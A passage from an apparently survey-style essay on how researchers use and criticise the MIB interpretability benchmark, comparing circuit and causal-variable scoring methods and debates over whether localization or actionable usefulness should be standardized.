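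*Programmable Semantic Interventions* follows the protocol more closely. At each place in the network, it uses the same number of directions as MIB's DAS baseline, so neither method has more capacity. It also tests the same number of random directions as a lower reference point. Like Mueller and colleagues' paper, it reports a single run per result, except at one place where it repeated the experiment three times. The spread there was ±0.9 points, or about one test example, so a one-point lead at that place is weak evidence that a method is better.

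Other researchers use MIB's data to study new questions. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* examines whether circuits explain a model's mistakes. MIB's harder science questions provide many such mistakes. Of the 586 in the public test set, Llama gets 122 wrong, Gemma 237 and Qwen 271. The MIB paper reports circuit scores on these questions only for Llama, so researchers reusing the data for Gemma and Qwen have no published ranking to compare with.

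Even when two papers use both of MIB's circuit scores, readers can come away with different winners. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their method with Matryoshka Attribution on twelve model-task pairs, counting addition and subtraction separately. Summed over the twelve pairs, 1 − CMD was 9.1 for their method and 1.0 for Matryoshka Attribution. The average CMD was therefore about 0.24 for their method and 0.92 for Matryoshka Attribution, which is worse than the 0.72 for MIB's random circuits. Yet Matryoshka Attribution has the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshoot, as they did on GPT-2.

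### Different scores for the same experiment

Researchers studying causal variables agree more on using interchange interventions than on how to score them. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares several benchmarks that use these interventions. CausalGym measures the change in the odds of an answer. RAVEL and most of MIB count how often the answer matches the expected one, while MIB's Mary and John task uses squared error. All three benchmarks share the baseline of replacing the whole hidden vector at the same place.

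*PLOT* (2026), which introduces another method for locating causal variables, objects that MIB's accuracy measure gives credit to interventions that do nothing, because it mixes pairs where the variable changes with pairs where it stays the same. *PLOT* scores the two kinds separately, so an intervention that does nothing gets 0 percent on pairs where the variable changes and 100 percent on pairs where it doesn't. Its main results average the two scores, so that intervention again gets 50 percent, but the weights are now fixed and the separate scores show the problem. MIB's scores could be split in the same way without new data.

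Circuit researchers also still use other tests. *IBCircuit* (2026) compares the components its method selects with those in circuits that earlier researchers found in GPT-2 small. The method beats the others on the Mary and John task but loses to ACDC on the task about years. This test treats the earlier circuits as correct, although they came from the same kind of patching experiments that the new methods try to improve on.

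In September 2026, *S^3martCirc* compared a new method with six others, including *IBCircuit*. It measured the size of the circuit and the changes in accuracy and logit difference when the circuit's components are masked. None of these measures can be converted into CPR or CMD, which measure what a circuit does when the rest of the model is disrupted. The paper still used the most familiar model and task, GPT-2 and the Mary and John task, so researchers had settled on a common example well before a common score.

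*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* had a better reason to look beyond MIB. It credits MIB with standardizing evaluation, but examines whether the worse of two circuits of the same size can score higher. Testing this requires knowing which circuit is worse, so the paper uses the models with built-in circuits from *InterpBench*, along with circuits from published analyses.

*CircuitKIT*, a software toolkit from July 2026, more than a year after MIB, states that faithfulness scores "do not compare across papers" because each team's code replaces activations in its own way, and changing this one choice can reverse the ranking of methods. It lists MIB among the benchmarks with fixed datasets. People who want to study their own task have to write matching pairs of original and changed inputs, which *CircuitKIT* considers the main reason circuit research has stayed with the same few tasks. Toolkit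 developers have an interest in saying that existing tools fall short, but *S^3martCirc* is an example of what they describe.

The remaining papers in the sample are weaker evidence of use. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses only the multiple-choice task from MIB, to study how consistent circuits are. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* and *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) cite MIB, but a citation alone shows only that their authors know of it.

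### Whether localization is the right thing to standardize

Some researchers think the field's standard comparisons should instead measure how well methods help people do things such as fix an error or detect a dangerous behavior. They think finding the parts of a model that matter for a task is worthwhile only if it helps someone do such things.

The Actionable Interpretability workshop at ICML in July 2025 took up this view. It asked for practical uses of interpretability against problems such as hallucination and bias, and for comparisons with fine-tuning and prompting. MIB can't be used for such comparisons, because a prompt doesn't locate anything inside a model, but Mueller and colleagues presented it there as a poster. In the post *Is interpretability for control or for science*, an attendee recalls someone asking the closing panel how to interest other fields in interpretability,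 given that outsiders often don't find it very useful. One panelist answered, not very seriously, that there was no need to convince anyone.

Some of the critics also helped make the benchmark. The Actionable Interpretability workshop (2026), held at the language modeling conference COLM, has seven listed organizers, of whom four co-wrote MIB and another two co-wrote *From Insights to Actions*. The list includes Tal Haklay, Hadas Orgad and Anja Reusch of the Technion and Geva of Tel Aviv University.

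All seven also contributed to the position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. In it, Orgad, Barez and colleagues call work actionable if its insights guide decisions toward goals outside interpretability. They grade this by how precisely the work specifies an action and how well it tests whether the action helps. They rank the Mary and John circuit low on both, though they consider such exploratory work essential, and they rank methods for editing facts in a model high. Even sympathetic researchers fall short of this ideal. At the 2025 workshop, 21.8 percent of submissions had at least one reviewer who complained that the work was not actionable enough.

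Orgad and colleagues, four of whom had helped build MIB, credit it with making it possible to compare methods in two widely studied areas. But they also cite it when they point out that many studies look only at the prediction of a single next token, whereas people use language models to write whole passages. They write that interpretability still lacks "agreed-upon standards", unlike mainstream machine learning, where a new method has to show gains on established benchmarks.

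Within MI, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar position. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for a real safety goal, and trying the simplest methods on it first, including prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning. Researchers should introduce something more complex only if these fail. Under this rule, many projects would never involve searching for a circuit. In the talk about the change, Nanda drew on Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognizes that it is being tested, where simple steering had worked better than complex methods. This single case agrees with AxBench, where prompting beat every method that worked on a model's internals.

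Mueller and colleagues published their defense of MIB before the DeepMind post, so they answer the objection only in general terms. Any benchmark reflects a judgment about what matters, and they claim that localization does, though not that it is all that matters. In their view, most MI methods locate something in a model, find features in its hidden vectors, or do both, so MIB tests steps that many projects share. This defense is reasonable, though limited. Someone who steers a model to make it safer still has to choose a layer and a direction, and would benefit from knowing which methods find good ones.

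The defense assumes that a method with a better MIB score will also do better in later uses, which MIB doesn't test. SAE features give some reason for doubt, since those with clear labels can be useless for steering. Some support comes from "Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors", one of the four contributed talks in ICML's program for the 2025 workshop, given by MIB co-author Jing Huang. If causal variables help predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs, finding them accurately has a practical use. A more direct test would apply the methods MIB has ranked to a task such as predicting errors and check whether their order stays the same.

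Usefulness is also hard to standardize. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is almost impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will help, and asked people to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. The DeepMind team leaves some room for curiosity-driven research, but recommends setting a time limit and checking the result on a proxy task. Teams could choose different proxy tasks, and their results would then be no easier to compare than circuits scored in different ways.
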